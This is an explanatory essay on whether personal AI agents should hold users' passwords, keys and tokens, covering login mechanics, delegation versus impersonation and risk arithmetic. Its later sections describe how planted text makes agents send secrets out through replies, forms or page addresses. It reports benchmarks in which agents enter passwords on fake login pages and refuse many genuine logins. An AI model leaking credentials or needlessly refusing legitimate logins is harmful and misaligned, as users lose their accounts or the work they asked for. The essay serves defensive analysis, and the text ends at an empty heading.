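# Should AI agents hold passwords, shared secrets and other credentials for the people they serve?

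## What passwords, keys and tokens prove, and what an agent does with them

A personal AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for one person in that person's accounts, such as answering email or booking flights. To do this, it has to pass the same checks as its user, which rely on credentials. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof of who is asking or what they may do, such as a password, a key or a token. Engineers designed most of the credentials now in use on the assumption that a human would present them. An agent can still open the account with them, but they are then weaker evidence that a human is making the request.

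*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, authorization and auditability, which everyday talk of "logging in" combines. Authentication confirms an entity's identity. Authorization determines what that identity may do and which resources it may reach. Auditability lets all parties inspect the claims and credentials and verify that nobody has altered them. In a hotel, the passport at the front desk authenticates the guest, the key card authorizes the guest to open one room until checkout, and a tamper-proof record of the lock's openings makes the stay auditable.

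Most online accounts limit access less finely than the hotel does. Anyone who authenticates with the password is, with few exceptions, authorized to do everything the account can do. That is reasonable when only the owner logs in.

### One login, step by step

Suppose a traveler, Ines, logs in to her airline account. Her password is a shared secret, a piece of information that both sides know and that one side repeats to prove its identity. (Strictly, a careful airline stores only a hash of the password, the output of a one-way function, which is hard to reverse.) When she types the password, her browser sends it over an encrypted connection, and the airline's server hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A match proves that the sender knows the password, but not how they learned it. Anyone who gets a copy, whether from a fake login page or from a leak at another site where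 Ines used the same password, can log in from any computer until she changes it.

Because passwords leak so easily, the airline also requires a second authentication factor. A factor is one independent kind of proof, based on something known, something held or something bodily. Ines's second factor is her phone, and she shows that she has it by entering a one-time code, a short number that works for one login. If the code comes by text message, the server picks a random number and sends it to the phone number on file. Typing it back proves that someone can read messages to that number at that moment. If the code comes from an app, the phone and the server both store a long secret called a seed, which Ines copied to her phone by scanning a QR code when she set the app up. Each side feeds the seed and the current time, usually counted in 30-second steps, into the same one-way function and keeps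 six digits of the result. Matching digits prove that the person logging in has the seed.

A stolen code works for a few minutes at most, and a well-built server refuses it after one use. That is still long enough for a fake login page to pass it to the real site while the victim waits. A stolen seed is much worse because it generates new codes until Ines sets up a new seed. The risk is less obvious when an agent knows her password and can also read her messages. The airline still receives two proofs, but both come from the same program, and whoever controls it has both.

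The last item in the login is the session cookie, which Ines never sees. The web's basic protocol treats every page request as separate, so without something to link them she would have to log in again at each click. The server therefore generates a long random string, records that it belongs to her account and sends it to her browser as a cookie. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request, and the service treats those requests as coming from her for a period called the session. In most cases the cookie is a bearer token, a digital pass that works for whoever presents it. It proves only that the request comes from something holding a string that the server issued after a successful login. A thief who copies it to another machine needs neither the password nor the code, and the copy works until Ines logs out or the session expires, which on some sites takes weeks. Some services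 also check that the browser or location looks familiar, and many ask for the password again before a sensitive change such as a new email address.

The cookie deserves more attention, because the makers of agents talk mostly about the password. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* describes a sign-in form that OpenAI added in August 2026 to the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, which runs on a remote machine and carries out tasks for the user. The user types the username and password, and OpenAI says that the model never sees them. But the session stays open afterwards on a computer at OpenAI, and the agent doesn't need the password while it lasts.

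### Secrets that stay hidden

Ines can prove that she knows a password only by revealing it, and whoever receives it can then repeat it to somebody else. Every shared secret has this defect, including the answer to a security question, such as the name of a first pet, and the code word a family agrees on so that its members can recognize each other on the phone.

A passkey does away with the revealing. When Ines sets one up, her phone generates a pair of mathematically linked keys. The airline receives the public key. The private key stays on her phone or in her password manager, a program that stores logins in encrypted form, and never goes to the site. A login then runs as follows:

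1. The server sends a challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The phone checks that the site's address matches the one for which it created the passkey, and asks Ines for a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
3. The phone uses the private key to compute a signature over the challenge and the site's address.
4. The server checks the signature with the public key. Only the matching private key could have produced it.

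An eavesdropper who copies the signature can't reuse it, because each login brings a new challenge. Someone who breaks into the airline's database finds only public keys, which can check signatures but not make them. A fake login page also fails, because its address doesn't match the airline's.

A passkey is a large improvement on a password, but the airline still issues an ordinary session cookie once it has checked the signature, and a thief who cannot copy the passkey may still be able to copy the cookie. By itself, the signature shows only that someone or something was able to make the private key sign, not that Ines was there. If she keeps the passkey in software that her agent can operate, the airline can receive a valid signature while she is asleep.

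### One booking, done by impersonation and by delegation

Suppose Ines tells her agent to book a flight to Lisbon for at most €300.

The agent can do this by impersonation, which means acting with the user's own credentials. It opens the airline's website in a browser, enters Ines's password, reads the one-time code in her messages and fills in the booking form. To the airline, the whole booking appears to come from Ines.

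The agent can instead work by delegation, acting under a permission that names both the user who gave it and the agent that received it. The agent sends Ines to the airline's own login page, where she logs in herself and sees a request from the agent, identified by name, to search for flights and buy one. If she agrees, the airline issues the agent its own token. The token has a scope, which limits what the agent can do, which accounts it can use, how much it can spend and how long the permission lasts. People use a simple form of delegation when they let an app read their online calendar, usually under a standard called OAuth 2.0. South and colleagues propose extending this standard so that the airline could verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action.

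The airline's log of the purchase might look like this in the two cases:

| Entry in the log | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Ines | Ines |
| Who made the request | Ines | Ines's agent, under its own identifier, on her behalf |
| Proof | Password and one-time code, then session cookie | Token issued to the agent |
| Permitted actions | Everything the account allows | Search for flights and buy one |
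| Spending limit | None | €300 |
| End of access | End of the session; the agent can log in again | Friday at midnight |

The difference matters when something goes wrong. If the agent buys a €900 ticket by impersonation, the log lists Ines as the buyer. The airline may notice that the request came from a data center and suspect a machine, but it cannot tell whose machine it was or what Ines had allowed. Under delegation, the airline would have refused the sale. Revocation, which means ending a credential or permission before it expires, also differs. Ines can shut out an agent that has a token by canceling the token, but if the agent has her password, she must change it and end every open session, including her own.

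A spending limit is also more reliable when the service enforces it. South and colleagues consider a user who pastes credit card details into the agent's context window, the text that the model has in front of it, and tells it to keep to a budget. That instruction works only as long as the model is reliable and nobody tricks it, whereas a limit enforced by the booking service holds either way. In their other example, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal opens every record as it would for the physician, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it writes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. The case is hypothetical, but the error is plausible because the login carried no information about what the agent could and could not do.

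South, who led the work on that proposal, later edited *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity. It says that agents often act in ways that can't be told apart from their users' own actions, and calls for delegation to replace impersonation. The case for delegation is strong, but a log of delegated actions doesn't show whether the user wanted them. As the white paper points out, clicking a button is a clear and auditable sign of what a person wants, whereas an agent must often work out its instructions from a voice message or a forwarded email. An agent that misunderstands the date could use a valid token with a €300 limit to book a €250 flight on the wrong day.

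Unlike impersonation, delegation also needs the airline's cooperation. South notes that an agent that operates a browser the way a person does bypasses the authorization controls that services attach to their APIs, the channels they provide for other programs. Makers of agents present this as a strength. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) advertises agents that can sign in and work even on platforms with "no clean API". This helps a user who wants the flight booked today at an airline that has built nothing for agents, but it puts the user's account at risk. The restaurant-booking service Resy, for example, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

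### The agents people use in late 2026

Meta's Muse is the agent with the best-documented user base. Meta launched it in the United States on September 8, 2026, and *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the European Union in December. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half. Mendes's *Meta’s Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days* (2026) cites an outside estimate from the research firm Sensor Tower that is consistent with that figure.

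The number of Muse accounts overstates how many people rely on the agent. Some weeks after launch, a little over 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. In late October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said about 25% of people who had created a Muse used it daily, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. If 10 million people had created one, that would be about 2.5 million daily users.

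Users can connect their most important accounts to Muse. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* lists email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and the smart home, and Сизов adds purchases through Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts. Meta's own description of its product, *Introducing Muse* (2026), says that users choose how much access each connection gives, such as whether the agent may only read email or also send it, and that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

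OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for its Pro subscribers. On December 2 it extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, according to its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Each dot has its own computer and works through the apps the user connects, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that a dot can also sign in to websites with logins from ChatGPT's password manager or from 1Password, an independent password manager.

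Grok Bot is geared more toward office work. It signs in to the tools and inboxes its users already have, and since version 1.0, teams can share a bot in Slack or Microsoft Teams. *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) announced that version in November under the company's newer name, SpaceXSI. Neither Dots nor Grok Bot seems to have a public user count comparable to Muse's.

Instinct, a startup's agent that people reach by text message, phone call or email, is much smaller. It passed 100,000 users within weeks of an invitation-only launch, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026). That count dates from September and is probably far too low now. The founder, Noah Shinn, was then claiming growth of about 10% a day, which would multiply the number of users by 17 in a month if it lasted. Shinn also said that 40% of users had shared a credit card with the agent three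 weeks after joining, according to 龙's Chinese report *用户日增速10%”！成立仅1年，“当红个人AI代理”Instinct估值已达100亿美元*. He had just raised a billion dollars and had good reason to advertise his customers' trust. Even so, the figure suggests that many people share sensitive details quickly once an agent has proved useful.

In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz said he would love the help but did not trust Muse, Dots or any other agent on the market with his email, bank details or health records. He said attackers could take advantage of the agents, or the agents could decide to go beyond their users' instructions.

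What an agent can do with such access depends on the role its user gives it. It can store passwords or retrieve them from a store, and log in when a task requires it. It can answer verification challenges, such as one-time codes, security questions and the puzzles websites use to block bots. It can also assure a bank, a relative or another agent that it speaks for a particular person. Sometimes no human is present on either side to judge that assurance. In an example from South and colleagues, a hospital's agent submits a patient's claim to an insurer's agent. Unless the two agents can authenticate each other, an impostor could pose as the hospital and file fraudulent claims, or the insurer's agent could reject a genuine one.

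## Deciding which secrets an agent may hold

Ines's agent needs her airline login to book the flight, and sooner or later another task will need her mailbox, card or bank account. She does better to decide about each secret separately than to judge once whether the agent is trustworthy, because the same agent may be a sensible holder of a streaming password and a poor holder of an email password. For each secret, she has to weigh what the agent could do for her against what could go wrong, and compare handing it over with her other choices. She can log in herself when the agent asks, pick tasks that need no account, or grant a limited permission where the service offers one.

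### What sharing buys

The most obvious benefit of letting an agent hold credentials is that it saves time. A login usually takes less than a minute, but people log in many times a week, and second factors have made each login slower. Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, cite a comparison of two universities in which second factors took up a significant number of working hours over a long period. The task that requires the login often takes longer than the login itself. An agent that can log in to Ines's airline account on its own can watch fares overnight and buy when the price drops, but it is much less useful if it has to wait for her to log in. People already trust agents to spend more than trivial amounts. Loosemore (2026), in *Here be dragons*, puts the average purchase through Muse at $200.

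An agent that keeps track of backup codes could also prevent some lockouts. Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 people about their accounts for *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*. One had moved between countries, lost the old phone number and could not get into either of two mailboxes for 30 days.

Some people must share their login or have no access at all. In *Unofficial Proxies*, Latulipe, Dsouza and Cumbers (2022) asked people how they help older adults with their banking, and found that those who help online often know the older person's login. *Beyond the 'Unofficial Proxy'*, which repeated a Canadian study in the United Kingdom, found the same practice there, where bank branch closures were widespread. In a report by the British broadcaster LBC, Caroline Abrahams of the charity Age UK described shared passwords as one of the risky workarounds people turn to when a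 branch shuts. An agent that pays the gas bill on request could give someone in this position back some independence.

Password sharing was common long before AI agents. In a 2011 study of 122 people by Kaye, summarized in *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020), a third had shared their personal email password and a quarter their Facebook password. About a fifth of those with a work email password had given it to colleagues. *ChaMAILeon* (2013) cites a Saudi survey in which 35.8% of 363 respondents shared passwords with family members, and an Australian study in which couples treated a shared bank password as a practical way to manage money and a sign of trust. Eight of the 27 participants in *Widely Reused and Shared, Infrequently Updated, and Sometimes Inherited* (2020) had given PINs for physical property to hired helpers such as cleaners and pet sitters.

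This history only partly supports sharing passwords with an agent. Kaye's respondents thought before they shared, and they shared mostly with partners and close friends, whom they could question afterwards. A sister who knows one password is also a small target, whereas the maker of a popular agent has access to the accounts of millions of people, and one flaw could expose them all. Text on a web page may also mislead an agent when it would not mislead the sister. But sharing with people did not always go well either. *I Might be Using His...But It is Also Mine!* (Song, You and Lee, 2021) cites a study in which 30% of 294 participants said someone had accessed their email or social networking account without permission. In some ways an agent may be easier to share with. It has no debts of its own to pay off, and Ines can stop sharing with it without offending anybody, whereas some people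 in the research the paper reviews found it a burden to end an arrangement with a person.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) presented 289 US adults who had used AI with scenarios from nine areas of life. In their written answers, participants often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. A password doesn't allow that division, because it lets the agent both do the work and make the final decision.

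### Accountability, and starting narrow

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US guidelines on digital identity, has published the firmest objection. Its 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, by the engineer Bill Fisher and the digital identity specialist Ryan Galluzzo, calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts", between humans as well as with agents. They object because sharing weakens accountability. When two parties use the same login, the service can't establish which of them acted, as in the airline's log of a booking by impersonation. Fisher and Galluzzo worry most about payments and health data, which depend on non-repudiation, the ability to prove later that a particular person did something, so that they can't credibly deny it. They want people to delegate access instead, with separate credentials for each agent.

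The argument is strong for a bank account. If a transfer goes wrong and Ines blames her agent, the bank's records contain only her own login. The agent's maker may have a log that supports her, but the bank can't see it and has no particular reason to accept it. An honest customer therefore loses something when she shares: her best evidence that she did not make the transfer. (Who then has to pay is a legal matter.)

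The argument is much weaker for a streaming account, so "all contexts" is too strong. Nobody needs to prove who watched a film, and Song and colleagues note that some platforms allow up to seven profiles on one account, which the owner shares by passing on the login. They cite a survey of 5,721 people in Britain and the United States in which 65% shared a Netflix account. But in their own interviews with 31 people in South Korea, they found quarrels when cost-sharing arrangements collapsed, so accountability matters a little even here.

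Cases are harder when the service offers no accountable way to get help. Latulipe and Havens (2024), in *Password sharing is common for older adults*, warn of financial abuse, but they also point out that banks have not given caregivers a better way to help. One remedy is a proxy account, a separate login for the helper. *Proxy Accounts & Behavioural Nudges* describes a prototype that 21 people tried. A separate login is close to what NIST wants for agents, and the prototype suggests that a service can allow help and still hold the helper accountable. NIST's argument is a good reason for banks to change their service, but if a housebound man's bank has no proxy accounts, it is a poor reason for him to leave this month's bills unpaid. Fisher and Galluzzo concede much of this. They write that services have little control over consumers' agents, that work on credentials for such agents is at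 an early stage, and that people will keep sharing credentials unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path".

In The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026), Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, tells early adopters to "start narrow" by granting an agent the least access that the task needs and extending it only as they come to trust it. Sullivan had an agent book a rental car without giving it access to an Avis account. Consumers need this caution more than companies do because they have no security team to step in.

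That works well for booking a car, which a guest can do. It helps less with the tasks that make agents most attractive. According to the same article, an agent that tidies an inbox needs full access to the mailbox. Ines also needs to know which kinds of access are narrow, and her intuition may be wrong.

### Four questions for each secret

Four questions can replace that intuition.

The decision should take into account everything a secret gives access to, directly or indirectly. A shop password may also give access to a saved payment card, and a mailbox password may give access to other accounts.

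**Can misuse be undone?** Ines can often cancel a booking or dispute a card payment. A bank transfer is harder to reverse, and she can't make a medical record private again once a stranger has read it.

**Can the secret be replaced?** Ines can change a password in a minute and get a new card in days, but she can't get a new voice. A voiceprint, the set of measurements by which some phone services recognize a caller, is therefore compromised for good once somebody can imitate it. A national identity number is nearly as permanent. *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter's study of how 50 major websites let people in, doesn't count social security numbers, driver's license numbers or dates of birth as authentication factors, because they are hard to change and an attacker may already have them from a breach. Keeping such a number from an agent therefore protects Ines less than she might hope,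 but each extra copy still adds some risk, which she can't remove by canceling the number.

**Do others rely on the secret as proof of identity?** If Ines's mother sends money to anyone who knows the family code word, a leak puts the mother's savings at risk, so Ines should not decide alone whether an agent may hold it.

Applied to some common secrets, the questions give roughly these answers, though they vary by country and service:

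| Secret | What it opens | Can misuse be undone? | Can it be replaced? | Do others take it as proof of the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming password | One account | Mostly | In minutes | Hardly |
| Airline password | One account, perhaps a saved card | Often, within a time limit | In minutes | The airline |
| Card number | Purchases up to the card's limit | Often, through a dispute | In days | Some shops |
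| Bank password | Savings, usually only with a second factor | Often not | In minutes | The bank |
| Mailbox password | All her mail, and the accounts it can reset | Only in part | In minutes | Everyone who gets mail from her address |
| Family code word | Her relatives' help and money | Often not | Once every relative has learned a new one | Yes, by design |
| National identity number | Applications and checks that ask for it | Slowly | Mostly not | Many offices |
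| Voiceprint | Phone services that recognize voices | Depends on the service | No | Those services, and people who know her voice |

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. A secret that is easy to replace isn't necessarily safe to share, because changing a bank password after a theft prevents another one but doesn't undo the loss. Only the streaming password does well on every question. The mailbox password does badly on all of them except replacement, which may surprise people who think of the bank as their most sensitive account.

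### Why the mailbox outranks the bank password

One person whom Hammann and colleagues interviewed said of intruders, "what I would worry about is my bank", but was less worried about email because it held nothing embarrassing. However, an intruder with access to a mailbox can read the old mail and also ask other services to send new messages there, such as password-reset links.

An account access graph makes this visible. Hammann and three of the same co-authors had introduced the method in 2019. It represents each account, device and credential as a point, and draws an arrow from one point to another if the first helps somebody get into the second. The graph also records whether a single arrow is enough or several have to combine. A simple graph for Ines looks like this:

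```
mailbox password ---> MAILBOX ---+---> airline
                                 +---> online shop
                                 +---> social network
                                 +---> photo storage
                                 +---> streaming service
                                 +---> phone company

bank password ------+
                    +--- both ---> BANK
app on her phone ---+
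```

Each of the six accounts on the right also has its own password, not shown in the drawing, but someone who can read the mailbox doesn't need it. At the airline, for example, they can click "forgot password", open the link that arrives and choose a new password. This only requires reading mail, so an agent with "read-only" access to the mailbox may be able to get into all six accounts.

Hammann and colleagues use such a graph to score each credential. They list each item's access sets, the smallest combinations that give access to it. A credential gets 1 point for itself. For each access set of another item that includes the credential, it also gets 1 divided by the number of items in the set. Ines's mailbox password scores 8, with 1 for itself, 1 for the mailbox and 6 for the accounts that the mailbox resets. Her bank password scores 1.5, with 1 for itself and only half a point for the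 bank, because it works only together with the app.

The score measures only reach, not value. The airline password scores 2, slightly more than the bank password, though Ines would much rather lose her air miles than her savings. The mailbox deserves its rank because it has both reach and value. It leads to saved cards, private photos and her phone company account. If that account lets her order a new SIM card, an intruder could order one and receive her text messages too. At a bank that sends its codes by text, the intruder would then need only her password.

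Measurements of real websites support what the drawing shows. In *Email as a Master Key* (2018), Li, Wang and Sun examined 239 heavily used sites and found that access to the mailbox alone was enough to take over accounts at 81.1% of them. Email alone could not reset a password at any of the six financial sites in the sample, but six is a small number, and the researchers couldn't test most banks because they had no accounts there. In tests by Wang and colleagues in 2024, the mailbox alone opened accounts at 44 of 49 sites with single-factor login, but at only 6 of 33 with two-factor login switched on. Somebody with both the mailbox and the phone could have entered accounts at all 33. Ines can therefore greatly reduce the number of accounts her mailbox opens by turning on second factors, provided that the agent doesn't get those as well.

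Strengthening the airline account's login does not help if the reset link still goes to a mailbox protected only by a password. Büttner and Gruschka grade each route into an account as low, medium or high. A login that needs several proofs together gets the grade of the strongest proof, but an account with alternative routes gets the grade of the weakest route. The airline login would rate "high" with a hardware security key, but the reset through the mailbox would bring the account down to "low".

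Hammann and colleagues also found loops in real setups. In three of them, two mailboxes served as each other's recovery address. A user with such a loop who gives an agent only the mailbox for newsletters may have given it access to the main one too. In 14 of the 20 setups, the most central point was a phone, tablet or computer, because devices hold open sessions and saved passwords. An agent that runs on Ines's laptop under her own user account may therefore have wider access than any password she could type in would give it. NIST warns against this arrangement for the same reason.

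The graph can also change after a break-in. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, extends the method to cover users and attackers who add or remove credentials. An intruder with ten minutes in the mailbox might reset the airline password and then replace the recovery address, so that Ines could no longer reset the password herself. Changing the mailbox password at that point would no longer protect the airline account. Cutting links is also risky. Radomirović points out in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* that missing connections have locked people out of crucial accounts, so Ines should keep a second way into her mailbox even if she keeps the agent out.

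### A break-even sum

Rough numbers help to show when saved time is worth a risk. The following example is illustrative, and every input is an assumption. Suppose an agent takes over 12 logins a week that would each have cost its user 40 seconds. That saves 8 minutes a week, or about 7 hours a year, worth $173 at $25 an hour. Suppose also that serious misuse would cost the user $20,000. Sharing breaks even when

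added yearly risk × loss = yearly benefit

so the break-even risk is $173 ÷ $20,000, or about 0.9% a year. If sharing raises the yearly chance of the loss by more than about 1 in 115, the saved time doesn't pay for it. Only the increase counts, because a fake login page or a leak elsewhere could cause the same loss without any agent.

The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Assumptions | Yearly benefit | Possible loss | Break-even added risk |
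|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $173 | $20,000 | 0.9% |
| A password manager already fills in logins, so the agent saves only 10 seconds each | $43 | $20,000 | 0.2% |
| The secrets open only minor accounts | $173 | $500 | 35% |
| The secrets open a mailbox and much else | $173 | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| The agent also saves two hours of errands a week | $2,773 | $20,000 | 14% |

Almost any competent agent qualifies to hold passwords for minor accounts. For a mailbox, saving a few seconds at login is a very weak reason to share the password. The best reason is the errands the agent can run, which are what most users want. But the two hours those errands save Ines count as a benefit of sharing only if the agent needs the password to run them. If she can log in once herself, or the airline issues the agent a limited token, the agent can run the errands anyway, and sharing the password saves only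 the login time.

The added risk is the least certain input to the sum, because tests of how often agents leak secrets do not convert neatly into a yearly chance. The sum leaves out any refund from a bank or the agent's maker, which would reduce the loss. It also leaves out the weeks of cleaning up, the exposure of health records and any harm to the people who wrote to the mailbox, all of which would add to it. It counts a dollar lost the same as a dollar gained, although losing $20,000 could ruin someone who has saved $25,000, and such a person should insist on a risk well below 0.9%. If a million people each accepted an added risk of 0.5%, the average user would come out ahead, but about 5,000 of them would lose $20,000 in a year. The sum also omits what paying their own bills again means to a person who cannot manage a login.

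The small percentages also complicate Sullivan's advice to extend access as the agent earns trust. After a year without problems, Ines knows a good deal about whether the agent muddles dates or buys the wrong ticket, but almost nothing about its risk of rare disasters. She would have a 99% chance of a year without a disaster if the yearly risk were 0.9%, and still a 95% chance if it were 5%. To rule out a constant yearly risk above 0.9% with 95% confidence, somebody would have to observe about 340 user-years without a disaster. Ines will never collect that much experience herself, but an agent's maker, or an outside evaluator with access to its incident records, could do so in days.

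## How an outsider can get the secrets out of an agent

Part of that added risk comes from strangers. Even if Ines's agent has no aims of its own and tries to do exactly what she wants, someone who wants her airline password can plant text for the agent to read, lure it to a fake login page, or hide malicious code in the add-on software it runs. A careless programmer can also expose the password accidentally by writing a program that prints it to a log.

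### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

A language model receives Ines's request, the rules from the agent's maker and the email the agent has just opened as a single stream of text in its context window, and no label reliably separates instructions from material to work on. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text into a web page, an email or a file, and the agent obeys it as though it came from Ines. Databases once had a similar problem, because people could type commands into a web form and the database would run them. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and user input separately, but language models don't yet have an equally reliable separation.

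An outsider can steal a secret this way if the agent reads text from strangers, has access to the secret and can send data out. An agent with Ines's mailbox and a browser meets all three conditions. The hostile text might arrive in what looks like a hotel confirmation. The agent can then send the secret out in a reply, in a form, or in the address of a web page it opens, because the server receives that address. The agent's activity log will contain a message or page visit unrelated to Ines's task, but she has to look for it, and the airline sees no sign of the theft until a stranger logs in.

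The attack works on real products. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX got past the safeguards of several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet.

Recent models resist injection much better than those of a year ago, at least in the tests published in system cards, the developers' reports on new models. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, according to VentureBeat. The rate for the later Claude Mythos Preview was 0.43%, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of its results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm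 Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists resistance to injection as the largest gain in its safety tests of Opus 5 as an agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, describes the model behind both as the company's most robust so far on an outside injection benchmark.

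Software around the model provides some of the protection. In browser tests on the older Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks from 8.0% for the model alone to 1.4%. So two agents running on the same model can differ a good deal in safety.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these numbers, and they don't measure credential theft specifically. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That bound assumes the scenarios are a fair sample of real attacks, but attackers will look for whatever the tests left out. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has the opposite interest. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection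 may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### Small rates and many attempts

A low success rate for one attempt can still mean a high risk over many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

which gives these results:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
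|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. Gray Swan's very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, the formula predicts near-certain success after 30 attempts, but VentureBeat reports 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

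The attempts are evidently not independent. Some situations are easy to attack and others hard, and an attacker who has failed 50 times has probably met a hard one. The Opus 4.5 results fit a simple model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of situations and no chance in the rest. On average, a single attempt then succeeds 4.7% of the time, and the chance of at least one success is 34% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. The formula is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast, but repeated attempts still make success much more likely.

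For Ines, n is the number of hostile texts that reach her agent. She can lower it, for example by keeping the agent away from mail from unknown senders. But an attacker rarely needs to target Ines in particular. Somebody who sends the same email to 10 million agents and succeeds with 1 in 10,000 has about 1,000 victims. Many agents also run on the same model, so text that works on one will probably work on many others until the maker blocks it, and losses would come in waves. A maker's good record is therefore less reassuring, because 340 user-years without a disaster, collected over a few days between waves, are poor evidence about the next wave.

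### Fake login pages

Phishing can get a password out of an agent without any hidden command. An email reports a problem with an account and links to a page that looks like the service's login page. The agent opens the page and fills in the expected fields, which sends the password to the attacker's server as an ordinary form submission. The login may even seem to the agent to have worked, but the browsing history will show an address that doesn't belong to the service.

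In *CredLeakBench* (2026), Ahmed, Fioresi and two colleagues at the University of Central Florida built a benchmark for this problem. They invented 15 services in eight categories, such as banking, health and shopping, and filled a vault with made-up passwords, identity records and financial details. Inside a closed simulator, the agents could open pages, submit logins and other forms and, in the inbox tests, reply to email. The researchers counted a leak when a value from the vault reached an unauthorized page, whatever the agent said it had done.

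The study had two main settings. In the directed setting, the user names a service, supplies an address and tells the agent to log in. In the autonomous setting, the agent has the whole vault and must sort an inbox that contains one phishing or genuine message among unrelated mail, without being asked to log in. Each phishing scenario has a genuine counterpart, and a "false refusal" means the agent submitted no form in a genuine scenario. Each model went through all 512 directed and 256 autonomous scenarios three times.

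| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Autonomous: leaks | Autonomous: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
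| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

Every model leaked in both settings. Opus 4.8 was also in Gray Swan's injection test, where attackers succeeded against it only 5.5% of the time after 15 attempts. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but a model that mostly ignores hidden commands can still type a password into the wrong page. After logging in to a fake site, agents also tended to complete the "verification" page that followed, which asked for identity and financial details.

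The averages combine very different leak rates for different kinds of deception. The researchers varied eight signs of a fake, including a misspelled domain, look-alike letters, a bare numeric address and a certificate warning. An unencrypted connection to the correct domain caused by far the most leaks. In the directed setting, Sonnet 5 leaked in 87.5% of those cases and Opus 4.8 in 90.6%. This is a real fault because anyone who controls a café's network could read the password, but it doesn't help a distant criminal with a fake website. Without the unencrypted pages, the directed leak rate falls to about 10% for Sonnet 5 and 23% for Opus 4.8.

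The agents also did much better when they knew what to check. With no guidance, directed leak rates ranged from 31.2% to 86.5%, and general advice to act safely changed little. When the researchers supplied the official domain and told the agent to compare it with the page's address, Opus 4.8's leaks fell from 46.9% to 12.0% and its false refusals from 18.8% to zero. Sonnet 5's leaks fell to 12.5%, exactly the share of scenarios with an unencrypted page. The comparison probably stopped nearly all leaks except those on pages where the domain was correct. The smaller models gained less, and Llama still leaked in 71.9% of cases.

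### Why refusing everything doesn't work

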